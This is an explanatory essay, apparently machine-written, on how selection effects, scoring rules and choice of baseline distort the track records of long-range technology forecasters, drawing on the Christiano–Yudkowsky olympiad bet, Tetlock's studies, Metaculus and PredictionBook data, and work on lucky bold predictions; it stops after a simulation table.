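# Selection effects in the track records of long-range technology forecasters

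## What a forecasting track record measures

A forecasting track record compares someone's past forecasts with what happened. People use these records to decide whose forecasts deserve weight. A weather forecaster's record grows daily, but a technology forecaster's grows slowly because a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. A short record depends heavily on which forecasts happened to enter it. A selection effect occurs when the way cases enter a sample distorts what the sample appears to show.

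In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, disagreed about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% (Christiano, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, 2022). In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). OpenAI had published the same score for its own model two days earlier.

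Yudkowsky came closer, but it is hard to say how much credit he earned. Christiano had proposed a scoring rule in advance. If the event happened, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given it twice the probability (16% against 8%). If it did not, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome only 1.10 times the probability (92% against 84%). One commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought even doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too strong and suggested 5% instead, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. He had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, and he looks right about that, since both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6 (Willison, 2025). Yudkowsky gave no probability for that question, so their forecasts on it can't be compared.

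### Forecasts, questions and dates

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For a yes/no question, a single number between 0 and 1 is enough. A question resolves when someone establishes the answer and records it.

A forecast's horizon is easy to confuse with its question's lifespan. The horizon runs from when the forecast is made to the date it is about, which was roughly four years for Christiano and Yudkowsky. The lifespan runs from when the question opens to when its answer is known, which was three years and eight months for their question. Someone who forecast the same question in January 2025 would have had a horizon of under a year, but the question's lifespan would have been the same. If an AI had won gold in 2022, the lifespan would have been about eight months, but the two original forecasts would still have had a horizon of roughly four years.

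The base rate is the share of a set of yes/no questions that resolve yes. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that specialists and other educated respondents had made in 1988 and 1997. Of the 42 questions that asked whether a listed country would openly become a nuclear power within 25 years, 5 resolved yes (12%). Of the 40 that asked whether a border would change or a region secede, 9 resolved yes (23%). Base rates can also change with how long a question stays open.

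### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: (p − y)². Lower is better. When an AI won gold at the olympiad, Christiano's 8% forecast scored (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast scored (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. If no AI had won gold, Christiano and Yudkowsky would have scored 0.006 and 0.026, and the 50% forecast would have been the worst of the three, so a single score mostly reflects whether the event happened.

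Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed scoring forecasts by the squared gap between forecast and outcome to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he explained that a forecaster under a bad rule may find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 30% chance, and the penalty is the plain gap between forecast and outcome. Forecasting 30% gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Forecasting 0% gives only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by misreporting. If the gap is squared, forecasting 30% gives 0.21 and forecasting 0% still gives 0.30. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to improve their score by stating something other than their real belief, and strictly proper if any other statement makes the expected score worse.

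Strictly proper rules also give a better expected score to a forecaster who knows everything another knows and something more, provided both use their information as well as possible. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) restates a result to this effect. The worse-informed forecaster may still win on any single question.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, though some authors reverse the sign. Christiano's was ln 0.08 = −2.53 and Yudkowsky's ln 0.16 = −1.83. The difference, 0.69, is the natural logarithm of 2, which equals Christiano's one bit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. This was a problem for Tetlock and colleagues, whose respondents used a scale with steps of 0.1 and chose zero for 65% of their judgements. They replaced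 every 0 with 0.01 and every 1 with 0.99 before taking logarithms.

Both rules are strictly proper, yet they can disagree about who is better. Take ten questions, one of which resolves yes, and two forecasters who give the same answer to all ten:

| Forecast on every question | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | −0.47 |
| 30% | 0.130 | −0.44 |

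The 1% forecaster does better on the Brier score, but the 30% forecaster does better on the log score, which penalizes the single surprise much more heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters persist even with unlimited data. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding how much a missed rare event should count.

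Forecasts of a date or a quantity need a scoring rule that covers whole distributions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score for "will it have happened by this date?" over every possible date. Lower is better, and the score is in the units of the forecast. Suppose an event happens in 2027. A forecaster who was certain of 2030 gave 0% to "it has happened by now" for three years after it had happened, so their CRPS is 3 years. For a forecast of one certain date, the CRPS is always the size of the miss; the same identity appears in *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for prediction models. Another forecaster, who split the probability evenly between 2026 and 2032, gave 50% to "it has happened by now" for those six years. Each year adds 0.25, for a total of 1.5 years. The hedged forecast scores better, although neither of its dates was right.

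### Calibration, discrimination and skill

An average Brier score mixes several things together, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the questions into groups by the probability that the forecaster stated. Call the stated probability in a group P, the share of that group that resolved yes O, and the base rate over all questions B. Then, weighting each group by its number of questions:

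- calibration error = average of (P − O)²
- discrimination = average of (O − B)²
- uncertainty = B × (1 − B)
- Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination

Suppose a forecaster says 20% on 50 questions, of which 5 resolve yes, and 60% on another 50, of which 25 do. The base rate is 0.3. Each group's stated probability differs from its actual frequency by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Each group's frequency differs from the base rate by 0.2, so discrimination is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the Brier score is 0.01 + 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.18.

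Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Discrimination, which much of the literature calls "resolution", is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen. Someone who states the base rate every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it is largest when half of them resolve yes. It equals the Brier score of someone who states the base rate every time.

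A skill score compares a forecaster with a baseline, which is a rule that needs no judgement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's score. Zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse. Brier's 1950 paper lists ten rain forecasts that together score 0.19, on an older scale that runs from 0 to 2. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a baseline of forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42 = 0.55.

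The table below applies the same arithmetic to the results of Tetlock and colleagues, pooled over horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. The skill column uses the base rate as its baseline.

| Questions and forecasters | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.56 |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.25 |
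| Borders, specialists | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.033 | 0.097 | 0.24 |
| Borders, others | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.038 | 0.092 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the nuclear specialists' advantage came from discrimination, since everyone was about equally well calibrated. In the two rows for non-specialists, the Brier score is much better on nuclear questions than on border questions (0.057 against 0.092), but the skill score is slightly worse. Border changes were more common, which made those questions harder to score well on, so a reader who compared only the raw scores would mistake a difference in question difficulty for a difference in forecasting skill.

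The baseline for these skill scores is unfairly strong in one respect, because it uses the base rates of the following 25 years, which no one knew in 1988 or 1997. It is also weak in another respect, because it uses one rate for all three horizons, so a forecaster could improve their score merely by knowing that more happens in 25 years than in five.

### Why a score needs a baseline

A high percentage of correct forecasts does not by itself show skill. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reprints the counts. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 forecast occasions, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 51 mistakes,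 while Finley made 95. If his forecasts are treated as probabilities of 0% and 100%, their skill score relative to always forecasting "no tornado" is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86.

That verdict is too harsh. Finley warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised a false alarm on only 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives Finley 0.52 and gives 0 to anyone who always makes the same forecast. So Finley could tell dangerous days from quiet ones, though he issued about twice as many warnings as there were tornadoes. A count of correct answers shows neither fact.

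How skilled a forecaster appears depends on the baseline used for comparison. Siegert tested computer forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009. Compared with the long-run spread of past summers, they had a skill score of 0.36, based on a CRPS (an error measure) of 0.138 degrees against 0.215. Because temperatures were rising, a rule that leaned on the previous summer did better than the long-run spread, with a CRPS of 0.179, and using it as the baseline cut the computer forecasts' skill score to 0.23. Siegert recommends using the best easily available forecast as the baseline, to avoid overstating what the expert adds. Technology forecasts often concern quantities with strong trends, and a baseline that ignores the trend is easy to beat.

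### Muehlhauser's search for old forecasts

For the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Luke Muehlhauser investigated how accurate forecasts reaching ten years or more had been. He looked for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts, and commissioned a new one. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies.

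Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. Anyone can check a 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would be 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate they had to be. Precise forecasts could also be hard to judge because the facts were not always available. For a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, the checkers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15.

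Most forecasters gave no probabilities. When half of someone's predictions come true, the result is good if they claimed 50% confidence and poor if they claimed 90%, and words like "likely" are too vague to tell which. Baselines were also missing. Someone who predicts only that world population will exceed 5 billion can be right every time, and nobody can tell easy forecasts from hard ones without applying a simple rule to the same questions. Incentives were weak or unclear. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies or their funders had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

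He gave two further reasons. Few studies could show why some forecasts were better than others, because almost none had assigned methods at random. Results from forecasters with other training, working in other settings, may also be a poor guide to the forecasts a grantmaker needs. The commissioned study was flawed too. It treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, which produced odd verdicts on forecasts that had claimed something else.

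In Muehlhauser's view, Philip Tetlock's earlier research on expert political judgement came closest to avoiding these faults, but only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published it in 2005. The 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues fills part of that gap, with precise questions, stated probabilities and baselines over 25 years. It rests on 13 respondents in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and it concerns politics, so the faults Muehlhauser found in the technology forecasts remain. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they grant that this meant "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

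### Four distortions and the unfinished questions

Better record-keeping would remove most of those faults but leave four distortions. People ask different questions about distant dates than about near ones, so a forecaster can seem to do better at long range because the distant questions were easier. Most predictions are never written down in a form that others can check, and the ones that are need not be typical. Audiences remember the people whose bold predictions came true and forget those who made similar predictions and were wrong. Scorers must choose which of a forecaster's successive probabilities to count, and the same person can look skilled or unskilled depending on that choice. Unresolved questions are a separate problem because they don't count toward the score until they resolve. Of 111 questions on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from the forecasting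 website Metaculus, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

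## Why distant questions can look easier to forecast

Studies of two forecasting websites found that, on one of them, forecasts made years ahead scored slightly better than forecasts made weeks ahead. Longer-range forecasts ought to be worse, because more can happen in the meantime.

### Three comparisons on two websites

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2022) collected forecasts on yes/no questions from PredictionBook and Metaculus, two sites used mostly by hobbyists. Anyone can post a PredictionBook question or rule on its answer, whereas Metaculus moderators apply written criteria. The first dataset held about 44,000 forecasts on 13,356 PredictionBook questions and about 48,000 data points on 557 Metaculus questions. Half the forecasts were made less than about four months before the question was resolved. The longest horizons were ten years on PredictionBook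 and just under four on Metaculus.

Charles Dillon, who was working on a similar study, objected that the Metaculus number was misleading. The data points were snapshots of the "community prediction", a median of recent forecasts that one new forecast barely moves. The site supplied at most 101 snapshots per question, so the data held far less information than 48,000 separate forecasts would. Metaculus later gave niplav access to the individual forecasts, 228,872 of them on 916 questions.

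niplav compared accuracy in three ways. Comparing between forecasts means pooling all of them and checking whether those made earlier, relative to the answer, had worse Brier scores. Comparing between questions means averaging the scores on each question and checking whether questions with longer lifespans scored worse. Comparing within questions means checking whether early forecasts on a question were worse than later ones on the same question. In the table, a positive number means that accuracy fell with time.

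| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus, snapshots | Metaculus, individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between forecasts (correlation) | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Between questions (correlation) | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Within questions (rise in Brier score per 30 days) | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.08 |

The within-question results are as expected, but the negative correlations are odd. On PredictionBook, long-lived questions got better scores than short-lived ones, and forecasts made further ahead got better scores than later ones. Both effects are tiny. An extra year of horizon improved the expected Brier score by about 0.003, compared with an average score of 0.16. On Metaculus, the between-question correlations are indistinguishable from zero in both datasets, so the evidence for the reversal comes from PredictionBook.

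The within-question slopes are also rough. They come from fitting a straight line to each question and averaging the lines. On Metaculus, the average line gives an impossible Brier score above 1 for forecasts made a year ahead. On PredictionBook, niplav had to drop questions with fewer than ten forecasts to get a sensible answer. The direction of the slopes is believable, but their size is too unreliable to extrapolate.

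### Simpson's paradox

An early version of the study grouped forecasts by horizon before calculating correlations, and reported a correlation of about −0.2 on Metaculus. In the comments under niplav's post, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, pointed out that the grouping was unnecessary because each forecast has its own Brier score. Using the individual scores, he got about +0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. niplav agreed and rewrote the analysis.

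Sempere then adjusted for difficulty by subtracting each question's average Brier score from the score of every forecast on that question. The result measures how much better or worse a forecast did than others on the same question. After this adjustment, forecasts made further ahead did worse on both sites, though the effect was still very small.

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that appears in pooled data reverses inside each group. Suppose a site has many short-lived hard questions and a few long-lived easy ones, and lower scores are better. Forecasts on the hard questions average 0.20. Forecasts on the easy ones average 0.05 in the last year before the answer and 0.09 earlier than that, so they get worse with distance. If nine out of ten forecasts made within a year of the answer are on hard questions, forecasts from that period average 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185. Forecasts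 made more than a year ahead are all on easy questions and average 0.09, so they look about twice as good in the pooled data.

niplav thought this explained part of the PredictionBook result but doubted that it explained all of it, because the differences between questions seemed too small.

### Dillon's study and the bias towards "yes"

In 2021, Dillon published his own analysis through Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He grouped 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts from 1,846 people by the time from forecast to answer. The last column gives the Brier score the same forecasts would have earned on average if their probabilities had been exactly right.

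| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The score improved by 0.022 from the top row to the bottom, and the calibrated score improved by 0.020. Calibration hardly improved, so almost all the gain came from forecasters giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, as people do when questions are easy. Dillon also checked whether better forecasters had answered the distant questions, and found that the mix of frequent and occasional users was much the same at every horizon. On Metaculus, where he had 798 questions, scores worsened with distance, as expected, from 0.151 within a year to about 0.17 at longer horizons.

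On both sites, things happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap grew with the horizon. On PredictionBook, he fitted a straight-line correction to half of the forecasts by people who had made at least 25. It corrected a stated 50% to about 45% when the answer was less than a year away and 32% when it was more than five years away. He warned against reading much into the exact numbers, since the corrected forecasts still weren't well calibrated at long range.

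It is less clear why people lean towards "yes". Most PredictionBook questions ask whether a particular thing will happen, and Dillon suspected that forecasters forget how rarely such things happen. He admitted he was reluctant to go below 10% for a plausible event that had years left to occur. He also considered whether people who know nothing default to 50%, but 50% forecasts made up a smaller share of forecasts at long range, which counts against that explanation.

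### How far ahead can people see?

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts stop being better than a coin flip. The method was to fit curves that rise towards 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%, as the horizon lengthens, and to note where each one reached 0.24. The answer depended almost entirely on which curve was used.

| Data | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
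| PredictionBook | 6,639 days (18 years) | 0.06 days (90 minutes) |
| Metaculus, snapshots | 1,339 days | 75 days |
| Metaculus, individual forecasts | 638 days | 111 days |

The exponential curve has to start at a Brier score of zero when the question resolves. Real forecasts made just before resolution scored about 0.16 on average, so the curve has to rise steeply to get near the data, and it soon reaches its ceiling. The logistic curve was allowed to start at 0.125 and could climb slowly. Neither fits much better than the other. On PredictionBook, the average squared gap between curve and data was 0.051 for the logistic and 0.058 for the exponential. niplav reasonably preferred the logistic because forecasts made 100 days ahead are clearly better than guesses.

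Fitting a curve to each question separately gave worse results. The average limit under the logistic curve was around 10²³ days, far longer than the age of the universe. The median limit was the same on both sites, at 4.18 days with the logistic curve and 4.64 days with the exponential. The fitting software's default starting values imply these same medians, so it probably returned those values unchanged for many questions. These limits are therefore very weak evidence about human foresight, and a claim that forecasts become useless after some number of years needs better support than a fitted curve of this kind.

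### Scores on Metaculus by time before the answer

Vasco Grilo, a writer on forecasting, gathered the site's own figures in March 2023. Metaculus calculated two forecasts for each question, the community prediction and a "Metaculus prediction" that an algorithm derived from users' forecasts. In the discussion under Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, he listed the average Brier score of each at several distances from the answer:

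| Time before answer | Questions | Community | Algorithm | AI questions | Community, AI | Algorithm, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the answer | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
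| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0 | – | – |

Across all questions, the algorithm's accuracy hardly seems to fall between one month and three years, and the community prediction even improves between one year and three. But each row covers a different set of questions. A question that lasted two years can't appear in the three-year row, so the lower rows contain only long-lived questions. The bottom rows also contain very few questions. In the AI columns at three years, a single question makes the algorithm look almost perfect and the community worse than a coin flip.

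Grilo found that long-lived questions also had lower base rates, with a correlation of −0.129 between lifespan and outcome. That relationship is weak, but it can matter because the differences in scores are small too. He reports an average outcome of 0.365, counting yes as 1 and no as 0 and scaling numerical questions to fit between them. If that average is treated as a base rate, the base rate for questions with lifespans one standard deviation above average would be about 6 percentage points lower. Someone who knew only the base rate would then score 0.21 instead of 0.23, a difference about as large as the improvement Dillon saw on PredictionBook between the shortest and longest horizons.

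Lifespan and Brier score were unrelated in his data (a correlation of 0.010 over 1,374 questions). If long-lived questions were a little easier, forecasters probably showed a little less skill on them, since they scored no better, though the effect is too small to be sure of. The figures also date from March 2023, when only 2,337 of the 5,335 questions had resolved. The average question, including those still open, had a planned lifespan of nearly 28 years, so the long questions that had resolved by then were a small, early and unusual group.

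### Why long-lived questions have lower base rates

People ask different questions about the far future than about the near future. Dillon considered using long-range data from PredictIt, an American political betting site, but left out its questions lasting over a year. Most of them asked whether a named person would run for president, and many had very low probabilities. niplav suggested that long-range questions tend to be about slow-changing subjects that experts model well, such as population or climate, while short-range ones are about elections and markets. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately asked the specialists they scored about slow-moving subjects. In all these cases, a good long-range score partly reflects the question writer's choice of questions.

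A question such as "Will this happen by 2035?" can also close early, because it resolves yes as soon as the event happens but can't resolve no until the deadline. Suppose an event has a 10% hazard rate, meaning a 10% chance of happening in each year if it hasn't happened yet, and the question has a ten-year limit. Then 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of such questions will resolve yes, but only 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% of those still open after three years will. The table also shows a rarer event, with a 3% hazard rate, and the Brier score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate.

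| Still open after | Ends in yes (10% hazard) | Base-rate score | Ends in yes (3% hazard) | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 65% | 0.227 | 26% | 0.194 |
| 3 years | 52% | 0.250 | 19% | 0.155 |
| 5 years | 41% | 0.242 | 14% | 0.121 |
| 8 years | 19% | 0.154 | 6% | 0.056 |

In both cases the share of yes answers falls even though the events themselves don't change. Whether the remaining questions get easier depends on where the share started. With the 10% hazard rate they get harder at first, because the share falls from 65% to 52%, which is closer to 50%, while with the 3% hazard rate they get easier throughout. Most questions on these sites resolve no, so the second pattern is probably more common.

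Early closing can also make a well-calibrated forecaster look biased. Someone who says 65% at the opening of each ten-year question in the first example is perfectly calibrated. But if those forecasts are sorted by how long each question took to resolve, as Dillon did, only 41% of the questions that took more than five years end in yes, so the forecaster appears to expect far too many events. All of the questions that took less than five years end in yes, so the same forecaster appears far too cautious. This effect could explain some of the growing "yes" bias in Dillon's data, but probably not all of it, because his short-range forecasts also leaned slightly towards yes, and early closing would make them appear to lean towards no.

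### Choosing the right baseline

Short and long questions have different base rates, like the nuclear and border questions that Tetlock and colleagues scored, so raw Brier scores don't compare them fairly. Suppose short questions resolve yes 40% of the time and long ones 10% of the time. Forecasting only these rates would score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on short questions and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on long ones, where lower is better. A forecaster who scores 0.20 on short questions and 0.085 on long ones has a better raw score on the long ones, but improves on the base rate by only 0.005 there, compared with 0.04 on the short ones.

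| | Short questions | Long questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Score from knowing each group's base rate | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.165 |
| Forecaster's score | 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.1425 |
| Skill against each group's base rate | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Skill against 25% on every question | 24% | 24% | 24% |

Relative to each group's base rate, the forecaster has 17% skill on short questions and only 6% on long ones, even though the raw scores make the forecaster look more than twice as good at long range.

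Using one base rate for every question causes the opposite error of giving credit for skill that isn't there. Always answering 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 over the whole set. Someone who knows only the two base rates scores 0.165, which looks like 12% skill, although that person can't tell one long-range question from another. The pooled baseline also hides the forecaster's weakness at long range by giving them 24% skill on both kinds of question.

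Weather researchers ran into this problem when they pooled forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond knowing each island's climate. The forecasts are for whether the temperature will be above zero. One island's average temperature is above zero and the other's is below it by the same amount, so the pooled base rate is 50%. They simulated 40,000 days and found that the measured skill rose as the two climates moved apart, when it should have stayed at zero. If each island's average is one standard deviation from zero, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. A forecaster who gives those probabilities every day gets a Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, which is an apparent skill of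 47%.

Pooling rain forecasts from places with different climates can greatly overstate their skill. Hamill and Juras examined 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States, using a score that counts correct warnings beyond those expected by chance. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but averaged about 0.28 when they split it into six groups by how often heavy rain fell. In a conference paper on the same problem, *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics*, they described it as a case of Simpson's paradox.

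Hamill and Juras proposed giving each group its own baseline and calculating skill separately for each group. Forecasting sites could do this by grouping questions by lifespan, preferably the planned lifespan, from opening to deadline, rather than the actual one. Nobody knows on opening day that a question will still be open in eight years, so a baseline that used the actual lifespan would include information the forecaster lacked. Hamill and Juras also suggested choosing events that are equally common in every group. A technology question, for example, could ask whether a quantity will exceed the level that its past trend gives it a 50% chance of exceeding. They conceded that this may no longer be the question the researcher cared about.

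Smaller groups make every estimate less certain, and there are few long-range questions to begin with. Base rates are also hard to set fairly. If they come from the same questions the forecaster is scored on, the baseline uses outcomes the forecaster couldn't have known, as it did in the comparison with Tetlock's respondents. Using only earlier questions avoids this, but the baseline can be weak. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, built one for each question category with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the past results before calculating the share of yeses. These baselines scored 0.248 on AI questions and 0.247 overall, barely better than answering 50% to every question.

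Suppose only eight long questions have resolved for the forecaster in the example, whose true skill on such questions is 6%. Eight is the number in the five-year row of Grilo's Metaculus table. A base rate calculated from those same eight questions will score about 0.079 on average, not 0.09, so the forecaster will appear 8% worse than the baseline. If each question's base rate is calculated from the other seven, the baseline will score about 0.103 and the forecaster will appear 17% better.

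## Which predictions get recorded and whose get remembered

Separate baselines for short and long questions make comparisons fairer, but they only cover recorded questions. Most possible questions never get written, and forecasters choose which of the written ones to answer. Years later, researchers find only some of the old predictions and decide which of those are clear enough to judge. Audiences get to know a few of the forecasters, often because of a single prediction that came true. Each of these four selections can make forecasters look better or worse than they are.

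### Choosing what to forecast

The questions on forecasting websites reflect the interests of the people who use them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a good score on such questions may not carry over to other subjects.

Forecasters who pick their own questions have even more influence over their records. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his bets. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, says that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an overconfident claim and then bets against it. Caplan also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. His record is good evidence that he can spot a bad bet, but weak evidence about how he would do on other people's questions.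 Organisers can set the questions themselves, as Tetlock did in his tournaments. But those tournaments used questions that were neither too easy nor too hard, so the results apply only to questions of middling difficulty.

Staff at Open Philanthropy can attach predictions to the grants they recommend, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that they had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, but staff had marked only 743 as true or false. Those 743 had an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

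Staff had not yet scored another 487 forecasts, mainly because they often wait until a grant comes up for renewal. They had reviewed the remaining 115 without giving a verdict, in some cases because the wording was too vague. If these 602 missing forecasts had an average score of 0.29, the full set would score 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. The scored forecasts aren't a random sample, because the missing ones come largely from grants that are still running, but the missing ones may well be no worse.

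The same person usually wrote the prediction, chose the probability and later decided whether it had come true. Prieto acknowledges that staff could, without noticing, have picked easy events or judged unclear cases in their own favour. Their longer-range predictions were about as accurate as their short-range ones. He suggests this is because staff avoid predicting distant events that look hopelessly uncertain, but readily predict near ones, about which they already have most of the information.

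### How luck makes reputations

Suppose 1,000 people each make one bold prediction, and each prediction has a 5% chance of coming true. About 50 people will be right, though they have no more skill than the other 950. A journalist looking for people who predicted correctly will find these 50. If all 1,000 make another prediction of the same kind, only two or three of the 50 will be right again, the same 5% rate as everyone else.

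A correct bold prediction is some evidence of skill if a few people are skilled. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are right 25% of the time and the other 980 are right 5% of the time. The skilled people will make 5 correct predictions and the others will make 49, so the chance that a person with a correct prediction is skilled is 5 in 54, or 9%, up from 2% before anyone knew the results. But about nine in ten of those 54 people were just lucky, and the 54 as a group will be right only about 7% of the time on their next bold prediction.

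In that example everyone made the same number of bold predictions. In real life some people make many more than others, and a correct one can then be a bad sign. Suppose two forecasters consider the same 1,000 possible events, of which 40 happen:

| | Events predicted | Correct predictions | False alarms | Events missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 20 | 12 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
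| Bold forecaster | 400 | 20 | 380 | 20 | 400 |

An audience that remembers only correct predictions will prefer the bold forecaster, who predicted more of the events but also made eleven times as many mistakes.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgement. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and three years of quarterly interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that the analyst who had correctly called the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts.

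NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to one piece of information often do. One economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, correctly forecast high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

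Denrell went further in the interview and said that successful bold predictions are no sign of competence at all. That is too strong as a general rule, because the evidence a success provides depends on how many forecasters overreact and how many have real insight. The field data come from one short survey about interest rates and inflation, and technology forecasters may differ. The practical lesson for judging them is to count failed bold predictions as well as successful ones.

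### Judging forecasters only after dramatic events

People often check who predicted an event only when the event was dramatic. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and Italy's Supreme Court cleared them in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that judging forecasters only on dramatic events can make a deliberately bad forecaster look best.

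The simulation drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance came from a part of each outcome that a well-informed forecaster could see in advance, and the rest came from a random part that nobody could see. The "perfect" forecaster always predicted the visible part, another forecaster always predicted zero, and the "extremist" always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives the average size of each forecaster's misses, so lower is better.

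| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

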